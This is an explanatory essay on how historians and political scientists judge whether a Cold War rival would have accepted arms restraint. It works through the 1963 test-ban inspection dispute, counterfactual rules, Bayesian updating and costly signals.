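# Judging after the fact whether a rival would have accepted restraint

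## The question and the two ways of getting it wrong

In an arms race, rival powers try to match or outdo one another in weapons. The most studied one ran between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1940s until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. For nearly all of that time, neither government could tell what the other feared or what limits it would have signed, and they based much of their policy on guesses about both.

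The end of the Cold War opened some of the record. Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, compared newly declassified American intelligence estimates with what former Soviet officials said in interviews about their own motives and decisions. A two-volume study for the Pentagon, which became public with the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), drew on similar interviews. In it a Soviet general recalled a 1972 exercise at which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, trembled when he had to push a button and checked with his defence minister that this was "definitely an exercise". His account is hard to reconcile with a Kremlin eager for nuclear war, but it is not evidence that Brezhnev would have signed any particular treaty. Historians also have only fragmentary material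 from Soviet archives, whereas they have had ample documents on American war plans since the early 1980s, according to Greiner in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*.

People could now ask, with some hope of an answer, whether the race had been necessary. That depends on whether the other side would have held back if asked, and whether it would have kept its word. Restraint here means holding back from building or testing a technology, alone or under a mutual agreement. A willing rival is one that would have accepted a stated form of restraint and kept to it, provided the other side did the same. A race against a willing rival is needless. Calling a race needless is therefore a counterfactual claim, a claim about what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Most of the evidence on how to judge such claims comes from the Cold War, and the same question now applies to the race to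 build advanced artificial intelligence.

### Misread motives or conflicting interests

The political scientist Deborah Welch Larson gave the question its standard form. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* (Larson 1997) defines a missed opportunity as a situation with at least one alternative that both parties preferred, or would have preferred, to having no agreement. This is a low bar, since the two sides need not like each other, and the agreement need not be the best one possible or settle anything else between them.

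Larson argues that states often fail to reach such agreements even when their preferences are compatible, because policy-makers misjudge the opponent's motives and intentions. Distrust then reinforces itself, since a leader who expects bad faith will dismiss a cooperative proposal as a trick. Some leaders also have domestic reasons to maintain distrust, because a foreign enemy helps justify their rule. In *Anatomy of Mistrust*, Larson examines five episodes that might have been turning points in relations between Washington and Moscow, and argues that the two sides' goals were frequently complementary.

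Realists, who explain world politics by power and the search for security, doubt that misreading was the main problem. Larson divides them into two camps. "Hard-core" realists hold that states compete for territory, arms and influence because their interests really do conflict. "Soft-core" realists blame the lack of any authority above states that could enforce a bargain, and think states can cooperate as long as each side reciprocates. Rosato (2026) argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers are always under pressure to arm against one another and almost invariably compete. If so, rivals willing to accept restraint should be rare. But the argument allows exceptions, and two states can compete hard in general while capping one kind of weapon.

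The most detailed realist-leaning reply is Jervis (2001), *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, which draws on the archival evidence available by then. Jervis concluded that the root of the conflict was at best a clash of social systems. Stalin needed foreign enemies to justify repression at home, and on Jervis's reading he could hardly have felt safe without a full American withdrawal from Western Europe. His successors were less fearful, but a frozen status quo held little appeal for them because they believed that history was moving towards communism and that they had a duty to help it along. American leaders would have accepted a frozen status quo but doubted it could last, so they worked to reduce Soviet influence wherever they could. Jervis found no sign in the Soviet documents then available that Soviet leaders were willing to reciprocate any American peace initiative he could imagine.

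For the Cold War as a whole, this comes close to a verdict of "unwilling", but Jervis is much less sure about weapons. From the mid-1960s, once the Soviet Union could retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, leaders on both sides kept competing because they feared falling behind, with little hope of gaining anything by getting ahead. Jervis thinks more empathy and political ingenuity could have moved them towards a common interest. The Soviet army in Europe is an even clearer example. Moscow kept it in an offensive posture largely because few civilian leaders knew much about it and Brezhnev did not want to challenge the generals. This posture frightened the West and made the Soviet Union less safe.

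The apparent disagreement between Larson and the realists is much smaller once the purpose of the agreement is specified. Ending the Cold War would have required a different Soviet Union, but limiting a missile or a test might have required much less change. Larson's definition requires only a limited agreement of this second kind.

Later successes also leave the question open. In the INF Treaty of 1987 the two powers agreed to remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe, which Greiner credits to the trust that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev eventually developed in each other. But Jervis points out that Gorbachev had dropped the idea of world politics as class struggle. If that change made the agreement possible, the treaty is weak evidence of what earlier Soviet leaders would have accepted. Jervis also warns that even complete records might not answer such counterfactuals.

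### Four outcomes and two errors

A rival is either willing or unwilling to accept and keep a specific form of restraint, such as a ban on testing a certain weapon. The government deciding whether to race or hold back does not know which.

| | The rival is willing | The rival is unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| **The government races** | Needless race | A race that the offer would not have stopped |
| **The government holds back** | Restraint on both sides | Being cheated |

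Two of the four boxes are errors. One is a needless race, in which both sides buy weapons and run risks that both would have given up. The other is being cheated, which means holding back while the rival goes ahead, secretly or openly.

Being cheated usually announces itself, because sooner or later the rival tests or deploys the thing and somebody has to explain why the government was caught short. A needless race usually stays hidden, because an offer that nobody made produces no event, and the rival's own building looks like proof that it would never have agreed. (Psychologists call this selective feedback: learning the result of only one of the choices one could have made.)

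How bad each error is depends on the technology. Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) analyzes this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In an arms race that fits this game, a government most prefers to race alone, then for both sides to hold back, then for both to race, and least of all to hold back while its rival races. Jervis finds cooperation more likely when being exploited does little harm and exploiting the other brings little gain, when mutual cooperation brings large benefits and mutual hostility does great harm, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. A government can take a chance on its rival if it could catch up within six months of being cheated, but not if the first side to get the weapon could disarm the other.

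Cold War planners mostly guarded against being cheated and gave little thought to the opposite mistake. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, was open about this in his San Francisco speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), where he said that security depends on assuming "a worst plausible case". He believed that the Soviet Union was not seeking a first-strike capability, the ability to destroy American forces before they could retaliate. But he called the question "in a sense" irrelevant because the United States would keep enough weapons to retaliate whatever Moscow intended.

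This rule is sensible for a force whose whole job is to survive an attack. But planners can't use it to learn whether the rival is willing to accept restraint, because they will do the same thing either way. Greiner describes a more radical version, popular from the mid-1950s, in which planners treated a one per cent possibility as a certainty. Planners who follow that version ignore the "willing" column of the table.

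### Why defence can look like attack

McNamara did see the other danger, and he gave the textbook example of it on the same day. His example illustrates the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* (2022) explains that the steps one state takes to make itself safer, such as building arms or forming alliances, tend to make other states less safe, so they respond in kind and nobody ends up better off.

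McNamara's example was missile defence. A system that shoots down incoming warheads harms nobody by itself, but from Moscow's point of view, a good enough system would let the United States attack and withstand the retaliation. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), McNamara expected that a heavy American system would push the Soviets to add offensive missiles until they had cancelled the advantage. The United States would then have paid for the system and faced more missiles than before.

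It is tempting to conclude that a rival who arms out of fear must be a willing one. Jervis shows why this is too quick. Suppose each side feels safe only with the larger army. Both want nothing but security, and no agreement can give it to both. Jervis calls a situation like this a "deep" security dilemma, and it contains no missed opportunities for radically better relations. Stalin and the atomic bomb may be the best example. Fear explains a good deal of the Soviet programme, yet Jervis finds it hard to imagine any reasonable effort that would have persuaded Stalin to live in a world where only the capitalists knew how to build one. (The hydrogen bomb, which neither side had in 1949, has to be judged separately.)

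### Three kinds of rival

What matters for the table is how the rival would have responded, and on that score there are three kinds.

A rival may not be racing, or may be racing far less than people fear. Around 1960, many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. In a later interview, WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara said that the Air Force had misread its limited data in good faith, and that in hindsight the United States clearly had nuclear superiority at the time. A country loses little by holding back against such a rival, at least until the rival decides to race harder.

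Another kind of rival races only because the other side does, as in McNamara's missile-defence example, and will stop if it can be confident that the other side has stopped. From outside it can look exactly like an aggressor because, as Jervis notes, the same hostile actions can come from the hope of gain or the fear of loss.

Another kind of rival would race whatever the other side did. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, described the Soviet Union this way in 1979: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." During the 1980 election campaign, Reagan claimed in *Address by Ronald Reagan* that there was already an arms race but "only the Soviets are racing".

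The fullest case for putting the Soviet Union in this last group is Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne's *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021), which reports finding no empirical evidence that American restraint would have brought Soviet restraint, and many cases in which American inaction prompted the adversary to act. One former official told them that the Soviets did not follow when the United States reduced its land-based missiles to single warheads. Much of their testimony comes from former American officials, who are not the best witnesses to what went on in Moscow, and several of whom had spent careers defending the programmes in question.

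Two of the older works they quote carry more weight and reach more mixed conclusions. The 1995 Pentagon study found that the number of Soviet weapons grew mainly because the defence industry needed steady production, but that the Soviets did respond to American advances in technology. The same country could therefore be a different kind of rival in each area. For anyone asking about a new technology, the second finding is probably more relevant. An official Pentagon history from 1981 concluded that a close look at the sequence of events supports no sweeping generalisation, whether about action-reaction cycles or "inexorable Soviet designs".

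Brown's line also has a logical gap, because it describes what the Soviets did when Americans cut on their own. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma would also build whether the other side built or cut, but would still prefer a binding limit on both to a race. Brown's observation, if accurate, counts heavily against the hope that one-sided cuts would have drawn a matching response, but much less against a treaty that each side could check. To belong to the last group, a rival would have to refuse the treaty too, or sign it and cheat.

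### What the judgement is for

One use of this judgment is to assign responsibility. Jervis calls the security dilemma a "no fault" explanation, since it makes everyone and no one to blame, and observes that this makes it politically and psychologically attractive. That appeal is a reason to be careful with it. It also helps to separate whether the rival was willing from whether leaders at the time were reasonable to think otherwise. A government can have sensible reasons, given what it knows, to run a needless race. Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, asks a related question, whether a buildup was the best way for a state to protect itself in the situation it faced. If it was, arming was the right policy, even if the race did harm.

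Judging past rivals also helps correct estimates of present ones. Glaser (2024), in *Fear factor*, distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones, with China and Russia in mind. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state by building up military advantages, showing resolve, and weakening it economically and politically. The same policy may make an insecure state more fearful and lead it to build more weapons. Governments have to decide which kind they face on thin evidence, and past cases are one of the few ways to check how often such guesses were right. A record of misjudging Brezhnev is some evidence about the habits of the people making the estimates, though it doesn't show that anyone is misjudging Beijing.

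Finally, a government must decide whether to make an offer. Larson recommends either a series of small agreements, which let the two sides test each other's good faith at limited risk, or unilateral concessions as part of a consistent policy. Jervis adds that conciliation is dangerous if the other side turns out to be aggressive, and that a full study of missed opportunities would also cover whether a tougher line might have done better. Small offers at least produce evidence. If the rival accepts, observers can check its later conduct against the terms. If it refuses, historians will have a recorded answer to examine instead of having to imagine one.

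## Stating exactly what the rival would have been offered

A recorded refusal helps a historian only if the record also shows what the rival refused. In late 1961 the Soviet delegation at the Geneva test-ban talks proposed to end all nuclear tests at once. Its four-paragraph draft treaty, TIME reported, made no provision for inspection. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, called it "completely, totally, absolutely unsatisfactory". Washington wanted a ban with inspections on Soviet soil, and Moscow was refusing that in the same weeks, so each side could truthfully say that the other had turned down a test ban.

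Anyone asking whether a rival would have accepted restraint has to fix five things first:

1. what each side would have given up;
2. which countries the agreement would have bound;
3. when the offer would have reached the rival;
4. how each side would have checked that the other complied;
5. which person or body on the rival's side would have decided.

In the test-ban talks, whether the rival would have accepted could depend on any of these details, including what each side would give up. In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, signalled that he would accept a ban that still allowed underground tests. According to ADST (2016), which compiles interviews with American diplomats, the Western powers had long favoured this as an alternative to a full ban. Delegations met in Moscow on 15 July, and the American, British and Soviet governments signed the treaty on 5 August.

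It also mattered which states would join. A State Department editorial note records that the Soviet draft that July named France as an original signatory, and that Khrushchev agreed to drop France after Averell Harriman, the American envoy, agreed that it was important for France to join once the treaty was concluded. China was not going to join. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963) reports that Chinese officials had told a British diplomat that nothing would deter their programme.

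As for timing, TIME's chronology of the talks shows Moscow proposing three inspections in August 1960, withdrawing all of them in November 1961, and talking of two or three again by early 1963. "Moscow would have accepted three inspections" is true or false depending on the month. By early 1960 Moscow had also refused a phased ban beginning with atmospheric tests, which is close to what it signed in 1963. (The offers that Washington could have made about the hydrogen bomb in 1949 were different again.)

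On the Soviet side, the decision was Khrushchev's. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, recalled that the deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, read Khrushchev's terms aloud from a memorandum, so a better argument in the negotiations would have achieved little unless it reached Khrushchev. Khrushchev may not have been entirely free either. According to Rusk's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk*, a Soviet contact named Zhukov told the American editor Norman Cousins in Moscow that Khrushchev needed results from his policy of seeking agreements, or the Soviet attitude would have to change.

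### One question split into three

Once the offer is clear, the judgement has three parts: whether the rival would have agreed to this kind of restraint at all, on what terms, and whether it would have kept the agreement.

People tend to mistake public positions for fallback terms, the least favourable terms a government has privately decided it would accept. Suppose Washington would privately have accepted no fewer than *w* inspections a year, and Moscow no more than *m*. If they disagreed about nothing else, a deal was available whenever *m* was at least as large as *w*, and failing to reach it would be a missed opportunity in Larson's sense. In early 1963 Washington was publicly asking for seven inspections and Moscow was offering three. If both governments had a private limit of five, they missed a deal. If Washington's limit was five and Moscow's was three, no deal was available, even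 though both wanted a ban.

The nearest evidence on the last part, whether the rival would have kept its word, is the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the American research organisation CNA, treats it as a success that ended in failure. Moscow announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. The pause took hold after seven months and a rush of tests, and lasted nearly three years, until Moscow resumed testing in September 1961. Readers can cite the three years as a reason to trust Khrushchev or the resumption as a reason not to, but neither shows how Moscow would have behaved under a treaty with inspectors, because the moratorium had none.

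Restraint lasts only if the rival agrees in principle, the two sides find terms both can accept, and the rival keeps the agreement, so the probabilities multiply. For illustration, if the chances of these steps, each given the ones before, were 80, 40 and 70 per cent, the chance of lasting restraint would be 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 22 per cent. Someone who considers only whether the rival wanted a ban will be far too confident. The steps also affect one another, since stricter checks make cheating harder but a signature less likely.

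### Rules for a sound counterfactual

Political scientists have rules for this kind of claim because they study events they cannot rerun, such as wars and revolutions. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, pointed out that anyone who explains a single event relies on an imagined case in which the supposed cause is missing. That case is believable to the extent that it is supported by known facts and general principles of human behavior.

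*Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) proposes six tests for counterfactuals, which Virmajoki (2020) goes through one by one in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*. The analyst should be clear about what changes and what follows from it, keep the assumptions consistent with one another, rewrite as little history as possible, stay consistent with established theory, stay consistent with established statistics, and draw out implications that other evidence can check. Levy (2015) loosens the statistical test in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* because security studies has few well-established statistical regularities.

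Specifying the five things makes the offer clear. Four other rules matter most when judging whether a rival would have accepted restraint, and a plausible story about a missed chance can easily break one of them.

A less suspicious leadership in Moscow might have let inspectors in, but that claim breaks the rule about rewriting as little history as possible. It requires changing how Soviet politics worked, and nobody can trace everything else that would have changed as a result. Levy makes the same complaint about the claim that a democratic Soviet Union would have meant no Cold War. Fearon expects small causes, such as a single policy decision, to work better than large ones. Supposing that Dean had been free to offer five inspections in November 1962 changes only one instruction to one man.

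Another story has Kennedy agreeing to three inspections, but it is unclear whether he could have done so. The historian Niall Ferguson would allow only options that people at the time demonstrably considered. Levy finds the further demand for written proof too strict, because leaders do not write everything down and some records disappear. He considers it a small change to imagine leaders taking an option they overlooked by accident, but a large one to imagine them taking an option they rejected because it seemed too costly or because they feared the reaction at home. Kennedy's advisers disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, so a lower figure was at least under discussion. But the story leaves out Congress. Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) gave congressional concern as one reason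 why inspections were essential, and a treaty needed the Senate's consent.

Fearon seems to contradict this rule. He holds that "it could not have happened" is no objection to a counterfactual, since a cause can matter even if it was bound to occur. Both views are right, but about different claims. Whether Kennedy was politically able to offer a treaty with three inspections affects whether he missed a chance, but not whether Khrushchev would have signed it. A race could therefore be needless even if no leader on the other side could have avoided it.

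The rule about consistent assumptions is called cotenability, the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term. It requires that the other facts in the story could still have held if the changed fact had been true. Fearon's example is the First World War. Stephen Van Evera argued that the crisis of July 1914 would probably have stayed local if Europe's leaders had understood how strong the defence was. Scott Sagan replied that purely defensive armies could not have protected distant allies, so the same change might have brought on other wars. In the test-ban case, the inconsistent story is that the world would have had a full ban with reliable checks if Washington had accepted three inspections. This story combines the Soviet number of inspections with the American procedure, which neither government had offered together, as far as the published exchanges show.

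The last rule is to prefer claims with checkable implications. The claim that Khrushchev wanted a full ban all along and refused only for show fails this rule, because any refusal can be counted as part of the show. It becomes useful once it implies something checkable, such as that Soviet officials drafted procedures for receiving inspectors. Virmajoki cautions that a failed prediction does not show which assumption was wrong. If nobody finds such drafts, officials may never have written them, or the archive holding them may still be closed.

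A counterfactual can fail even if it changes very little. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the Paris summit collapsed. Cancelling that flight would be a very small change. But that August, by TIME's chronology, the Soviet figure was three inspections and the American figure was 20. A successful summit would have had to close most of that gap, and cancelling the flight does not explain how.

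Levy also advises keeping the time span short and watching for later events that would have pushed history back onto its old course. A full ban signed in 1963 would have faced the same pressures to test that, according to the National Security Archive (2003), had ended the moratorium on both sides. It would then have faced China's first nuclear test in 1964. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* reports that underground testing went on for three more decades. The claim that a full ban would have prevented all those tests is much harder to defend than the claim that Khrushchev would have signed it.

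### Three inspections against seven

In April 1962 the American and British governments argued that on-site inspections would sometimes be needed because instruments could record a disturbance in the ground and roughly locate it, but in many cases could not tell an earthquake from an explosion. A State Department editorial note quotes their statement.

*Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties* (Brac, 1984) gives the familiar account, in which the Soviet Union raised its offer to three inspections a year, the United States lowered its demand to seven, and they got only a partial ban because they could not agree on an inspection protocol. Those numbers are accurate only for a few months of 1963. The table combines TIME's chronology, the letters of Dean and Kennedy, and a letter from Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department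 of State to the Embassy* (1963). The last row comes from a July 1963 news report on Realtime1960s.

| Date | Western figure (a year) | Soviet figure (a year) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 | TIME |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none | TIME, Dean |
| November 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 | Dean |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 | TIME |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 | State Department |
| July 1963 | inspections still wanted | none | Realtime1960s |

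The Western figure fell by about two thirds in under three years, while the Soviet figure never rose above three.

There is a decent case that the number of inspections was the real obstacle, and that a misunderstanding made it worse. In December 1962 Khrushchev accepted the principle of inspection, apparently believing that Dean had told Kuznetsov the United States might take between two and four a year. Dean denied this in a letter, writing that he had said eight to ten and that Kuznetsov had replied "then there can be no agreement". But Dean's own account shows how the confusion could have started. He had earlier told Kuznetsov that if the Soviet Union accepted obligatory inspection in theory, it would find the Americans reasonable. When Kuznetsov reminded him that he had spoken of a "small" number, Dean didn't dispute the word, but decided it was time to say what it meant. He wrote the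 letter months later to rebut Kuznetsov in the conference record, so it is advocacy, and a historian would want to compare it with the report he says he sent to Washington at the time.

Cousins told Rusk that, according to Zhukov, Khrushchev had been convinced that three inspections would fully satisfy Washington. Zhukov said that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had told him two or three would be enough, and that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked". This is third-hand testimony from someone with a reason to make his side look wronged. Rusk's memorandum places the visit in December 1962, but Kennedy's letter rejecting the figure is dated 28 December, so Zhukov may have meant Dean's earlier refusal. Still, Kennedy later wrote to Khrushchev of "an honest misunderstanding", in a *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*. In April he and Macmillan told Khrushchev that the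 gap between three and seven should not be impossible to close. The Harvard Crimson had argued in March that both sides had tacitly conceded the principle.

The case against is that the two sides' numbers referred to different kinds of inspection. Kuznetsov meant "invitational" inspections, while Dean wanted obligatory ones, which an international commission could order after an unidentified event. Dean could not tell from Khrushchev's wording whether inspectors would have an unquestioned right to go. Kennedy took Khrushchev to mean that inspections should be limited to earthquake zones, and objected that a tremor outside those zones would be the most suspicious kind. Kuznetsov also told Dean that national instruments were entirely sufficient, but declined to offer evidence. On 7 January 1963 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that inspection was "not necessary" and that he was consenting to two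 or three a year only for the sake of agreement.

The number of inspections was one of several open points. Three inspections that Moscow could refuse might have been worth less to Washington than one it could not refuse. In April Kennedy and Macmillan described the result as an impasse over the order of business. By their account, Khrushchev wanted to settle the quota first and said the rest would follow easily, while they did not think they could agree on a quota until most of the rest was settled.

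This may have been a dispute over terms or a refusal in principle expressed as a number. Some kinds of evidence would look different in the two cases.

One sign that a government is haggling over terms is that it gives ground when the other side does. Khrushchev agreed to relocate two of the automatic seismic stations he had offered, as Kennedy wished. He did not change his inspection figure, although Kennedy had hoped he would match the American reduction. That is consistent with a refusal in principle, but also with Khrushchev believing he had already offered what the Americans had asked for.

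A rival's willingness to discuss details is also evidence of whether it would have accepted. A government that expects to receive inspectors has to care who chooses the site and how the team gets there. According to a State Department editorial note, Western delegates at the talks of January 1963 complained that the Soviet side would not clarify its views on verification, and the Soviet delegate ended the talks on 31 January. This counts somewhat against Khrushchev's willingness, though a negotiator who fears that the other side will accept each concession and ask for more would also want to settle the number of inspections first.

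The Soviet response to a compromise would be better evidence of whether Khrushchev's December offer was empty. In April 1963 the two ambassadors in Moscow proposed a lump sum of inspections spread over seven years. Press reports, such as *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* on Papers Past, put the figure at 30. Over seven years the Soviet position came to 21 inspections and the American one to 49, so 30 was much nearer to Moscow's. If the number had been the only obstacle, the proposal should have drawn at least a counter-offer. By July the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, would accept no on-site inspection. But by then a partial ban that needed no inspectors was available, and Khrushchev had less reason to make concessions for a full one. The July refusal is therefore only weak evidence that the December offer was empty.

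Evidence from before the quarrel over numbers is easier to interpret, because hurt feelings cannot explain it. In November 1961 Moscow was already saying that the West wanted inspections in order to send in "NATO spies". According to a State Department editorial note, the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, doubted in July 1962 that Khrushchev would agree to more than one or two inspections a year. He thought Khrushchev would probably agree to none, because Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the West wanted to locate his missiles. Thompson's figure proved wrong within months, which is a reason not to treat his forecast as a finding, but the fear he described fits the hedged wording that Dean heard that autumn.

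The most useful evidence would be Khrushchev's private instructions. A paper authorising Kuznetsov to accept five inspections, or setting rules for escorting foreign teams, would be strong evidence that the dispute was over terms, while one recommending the offer because the Americans were sure to refuse it would be evidence against that. Without either, it seems fair to conclude that the number of inspections was not the only obstacle, and that we cannot tell from the exchanges between the two governments whether it was the decisive one.

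### Whether such claims can be tested

The main objection is that nobody can run 1963 again with a different offer. Goodman wrote that a counterfactual "can never be subjected to any direct empirical test", and historians such as A. J. P. Taylor thought their profession should not study what did not happen. E. H. Carr objected more sharply that people choose the turning points arbitrarily and then imagine whatever consequences suit them. This is a danger in arms races, where officials who ran the programmes and campaigners who opposed them all have a favourite version of the past.

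The objection to discussing what might have happened applies equally to the claim that the race was necessary, which means that the rival would have gone ahead whatever anyone offered. A person who accepts the objection has to give up that claim along with its opposite. Fearon admits that no method can determine precisely what would have happened, but he thinks analysts can still judge some arguments more credible than others by how well they use historical detail and theories about human behaviour.

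Lebow (2000) argues in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* that factual and counterfactual history differ only in degree. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, many American officials and scholars held that Khrushchev would never have sent missiles to Cuba if Kennedy had looked tougher beforehand. Evidence that emerged under Gorbachev suggested instead that Khrushchev sent the missiles in secret because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared that the American navy would stop the ships. The old claim depended on what Khrushchev believed, so later evidence could bear on it even though nobody could rerun the crisis. But Lebow reports that he and Janice Gross Stein worked through archives in four countries and still found no hard evidence of the motives behind some of the key decisions.

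The wording of the question also affects the answer. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the missile crisis became inevitable, and when all the more violent endings became impossible. These are logically the same question, but the experts saw more room for things to have gone differently when asked about the endings that did not happen. Someone judging the test-ban talks can guard against this by asking both when failure became certain and when success became impossible, and treating a large gap between the two answers as a sign that the judgement is unreliable.

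Claims about what a rival would have accepted can be ranked by their evidence, as the 1963 case shows, though this is less ambitious than testing them. The best-supported claim is that Khrushchev would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water with no inspectors, because he signed one. The next is that Moscow would have signed a full ban without inspection, which it proposed in 1961, although nobody could then have verified whether it kept its word. The claim that it would have accepted a full ban with three inspections on Soviet terms is nearly as well supported, by Khrushchev's letters from December 1962 and January 1963. The claim that it would have accepted a full ban with seven obligatory inspections ranks near the bottom, because Moscow repeatedly refused those terms.

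The likelihood that the Soviet Union would have accepted three obligatory inspections a year, with inspectors free to choose the site, is somewhere in the middle, and there is little evidence for or against it. The familiar story of a ban lost over four inspections a year depends on the claim that it would have accepted these terms, or similar ones with four or five inspections. A single Soviet document could also change the estimate for this claim more than for any of the others.

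## What the rival's conduct at the time can show

A document can be strong evidence that a rival would have accepted restraint if an unwilling rival would hardly ever have written it. Governments in an arms race seldom see such documents. They mostly see the rival building weapons. Once both sides are racing, an observer can learn very little from that, because a rival that races only because the other side does looks much the same as one that would race anyway.

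### How far one piece of evidence should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, puts a number on "very little". In its odds form it reads:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 30 per cent means odds of 30 to 70. The prior is the probability before the new evidence is considered. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the rival was willing to accept restraint, divided by its probability if the rival was not. If a willing and an unwilling rival were equally likely to behave as this one did, the ratio is one and the evidence should not change the estimate.

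The figures below are illustrative. Each row starts afresh from a prior of 30 per cent that the rival was willing.

| Evidence | Probability if willing | Probability if unwilling | Likelihood ratio | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival raced alongside the other side | 95% | 100% | 0.95 | 29% |
| The rival refused a concrete offer | 30% | 90% | 0.33 | 12.5% |
| The rival's secret instructions contain terms it would accept | 20% | 1% | 20 | about 90% |

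For the refusal, odds of 3 to 7 divided by three are 1 to 7, or one chance in eight.

A rival that is racing because the other side is racing will keep racing next year, so it would be a mistake to count every further year of racing as fresh evidence. Multiplying by 0.95 ten times, once for each year, would wrongly bring the estimate down to 20 per cent.

If one side has paused, a rival's decision to keep racing is better evidence that it would have refused restraint. Suppose a willing rival would build through a one-sided pause half the time, because it wants a mutual limit, and an unwilling one would do so 95 per cent of the time. Starting from a 30 per cent chance that the rival is willing, the probability falls to 18 per cent if it keeps building and rises to 81 per cent if it stops too. The government that pauses risks being cheated while it waits for this evidence.

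The secret instructions raise the estimate so much because an unwilling rival is assumed to write such a paper only 1 per cent of the time. If that figure were 5 per cent, perhaps because the rival might plant one, the estimate would reach only 63 per cent. Failing to find such a paper lowers the estimate only from 30 to about 26 per cent, because even a willing rival leaves one within reach just 20 per cent of the time in this example. Someone who agrees with Rosato that great powers almost always compete might start at 5 per cent instead of 30, and the same instructions would bring that person to roughly even odds.

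### Speeches and public proposals

We can also use the likelihood ratio to roughly rank the evidence available at the time, from least to most useful: speeches and propaganda, public proposals, unilateral steps that required a sacrifice, replies to specific offers, and intercepted instructions.

Speeches rank last as evidence because a government can make them whatever it intends. At the Washington naval conference of 1921, Japan's delegates said they wanted to "escape the burden of defense that stifles our industry", as The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* records. They turned out to mean it, but a government secretly planning to build more warships would have said the same. Speeches can still be worth something. Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, use a formal model to argue that a state can reassure others just by consistently describing itself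 as cooperative, because a hostile state is worse off when it has to hide what it is doing.

A public proposal carries slightly more risk, since the other side might accept it, but a government that is sure of a refusal risks nothing. In January 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed full nuclear disarmament. According to the Nuclear Museum, which draws on the historian Richard Rhodes, Soviet military leaders opposed abolition and had devised the plan as propaganda, expecting the Americans to reject it. Gorbachev, however, wanted abolition and meant the offer seriously. Nobody in Washington could have determined from the text alone whether it was sincere. Ronald Reagan's diaries show that his first private reaction was favourable, according to the National Security Archive, yet Gorbachev always believed that the West had dismissed the plan.

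### Costly signals and the Soviet test moratorium

Political scientists use the term "costly signal" for a step that an insincere government would not take just to appear sincere. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that trustworthy governments can reassure each other with such signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A costly step therefore reassures only if a willing rival would think it worth the risk and an unwilling rival would not.

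In a simplified example with invented figures, a government is considering halting its own tests for a year. If the other side ignores the gesture, the government loses 10 points' worth of military progress. If the other side responds, a willing government gains 30 points because it gets the mutual halt it wants, while an unwilling one gains only 5, from whatever it can get away with during the halt. On average, a willing government gains from the gesture if the chance of a response is above 25 per cent, and an unwilling one gains only if it is above 67 per cent. Between those two figures, only a willing government makes the gesture, so the other side can treat it as strong evidence of willingness.

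A rival's cooperative gesture is uninformative when the other side's response is almost certain. If the other side is almost certain to reciprocate, even a government unwilling to accept restraint will make the gesture. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* uses a formal model to identify a related tension between inducing cooperation now and building trust for later. If the other side is almost certain to ignore the gesture, even a willing government won't make it, so silence from a rival that expects a rebuff is poor evidence of bad intentions.

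Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for its predictions about the direction in which signals work. Laboratory subjects don't face pressure from a military, however, and in real cases it matters a good deal who stands to lose by sending the signal. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, examined nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States and found that American officials misjudged four of them, three in 1955 and 1956. Bowen argues that they believed a signal when Soviet leaders had risked their own political position, for instance by acting against the military's interests, and that expense to the country was not enough.

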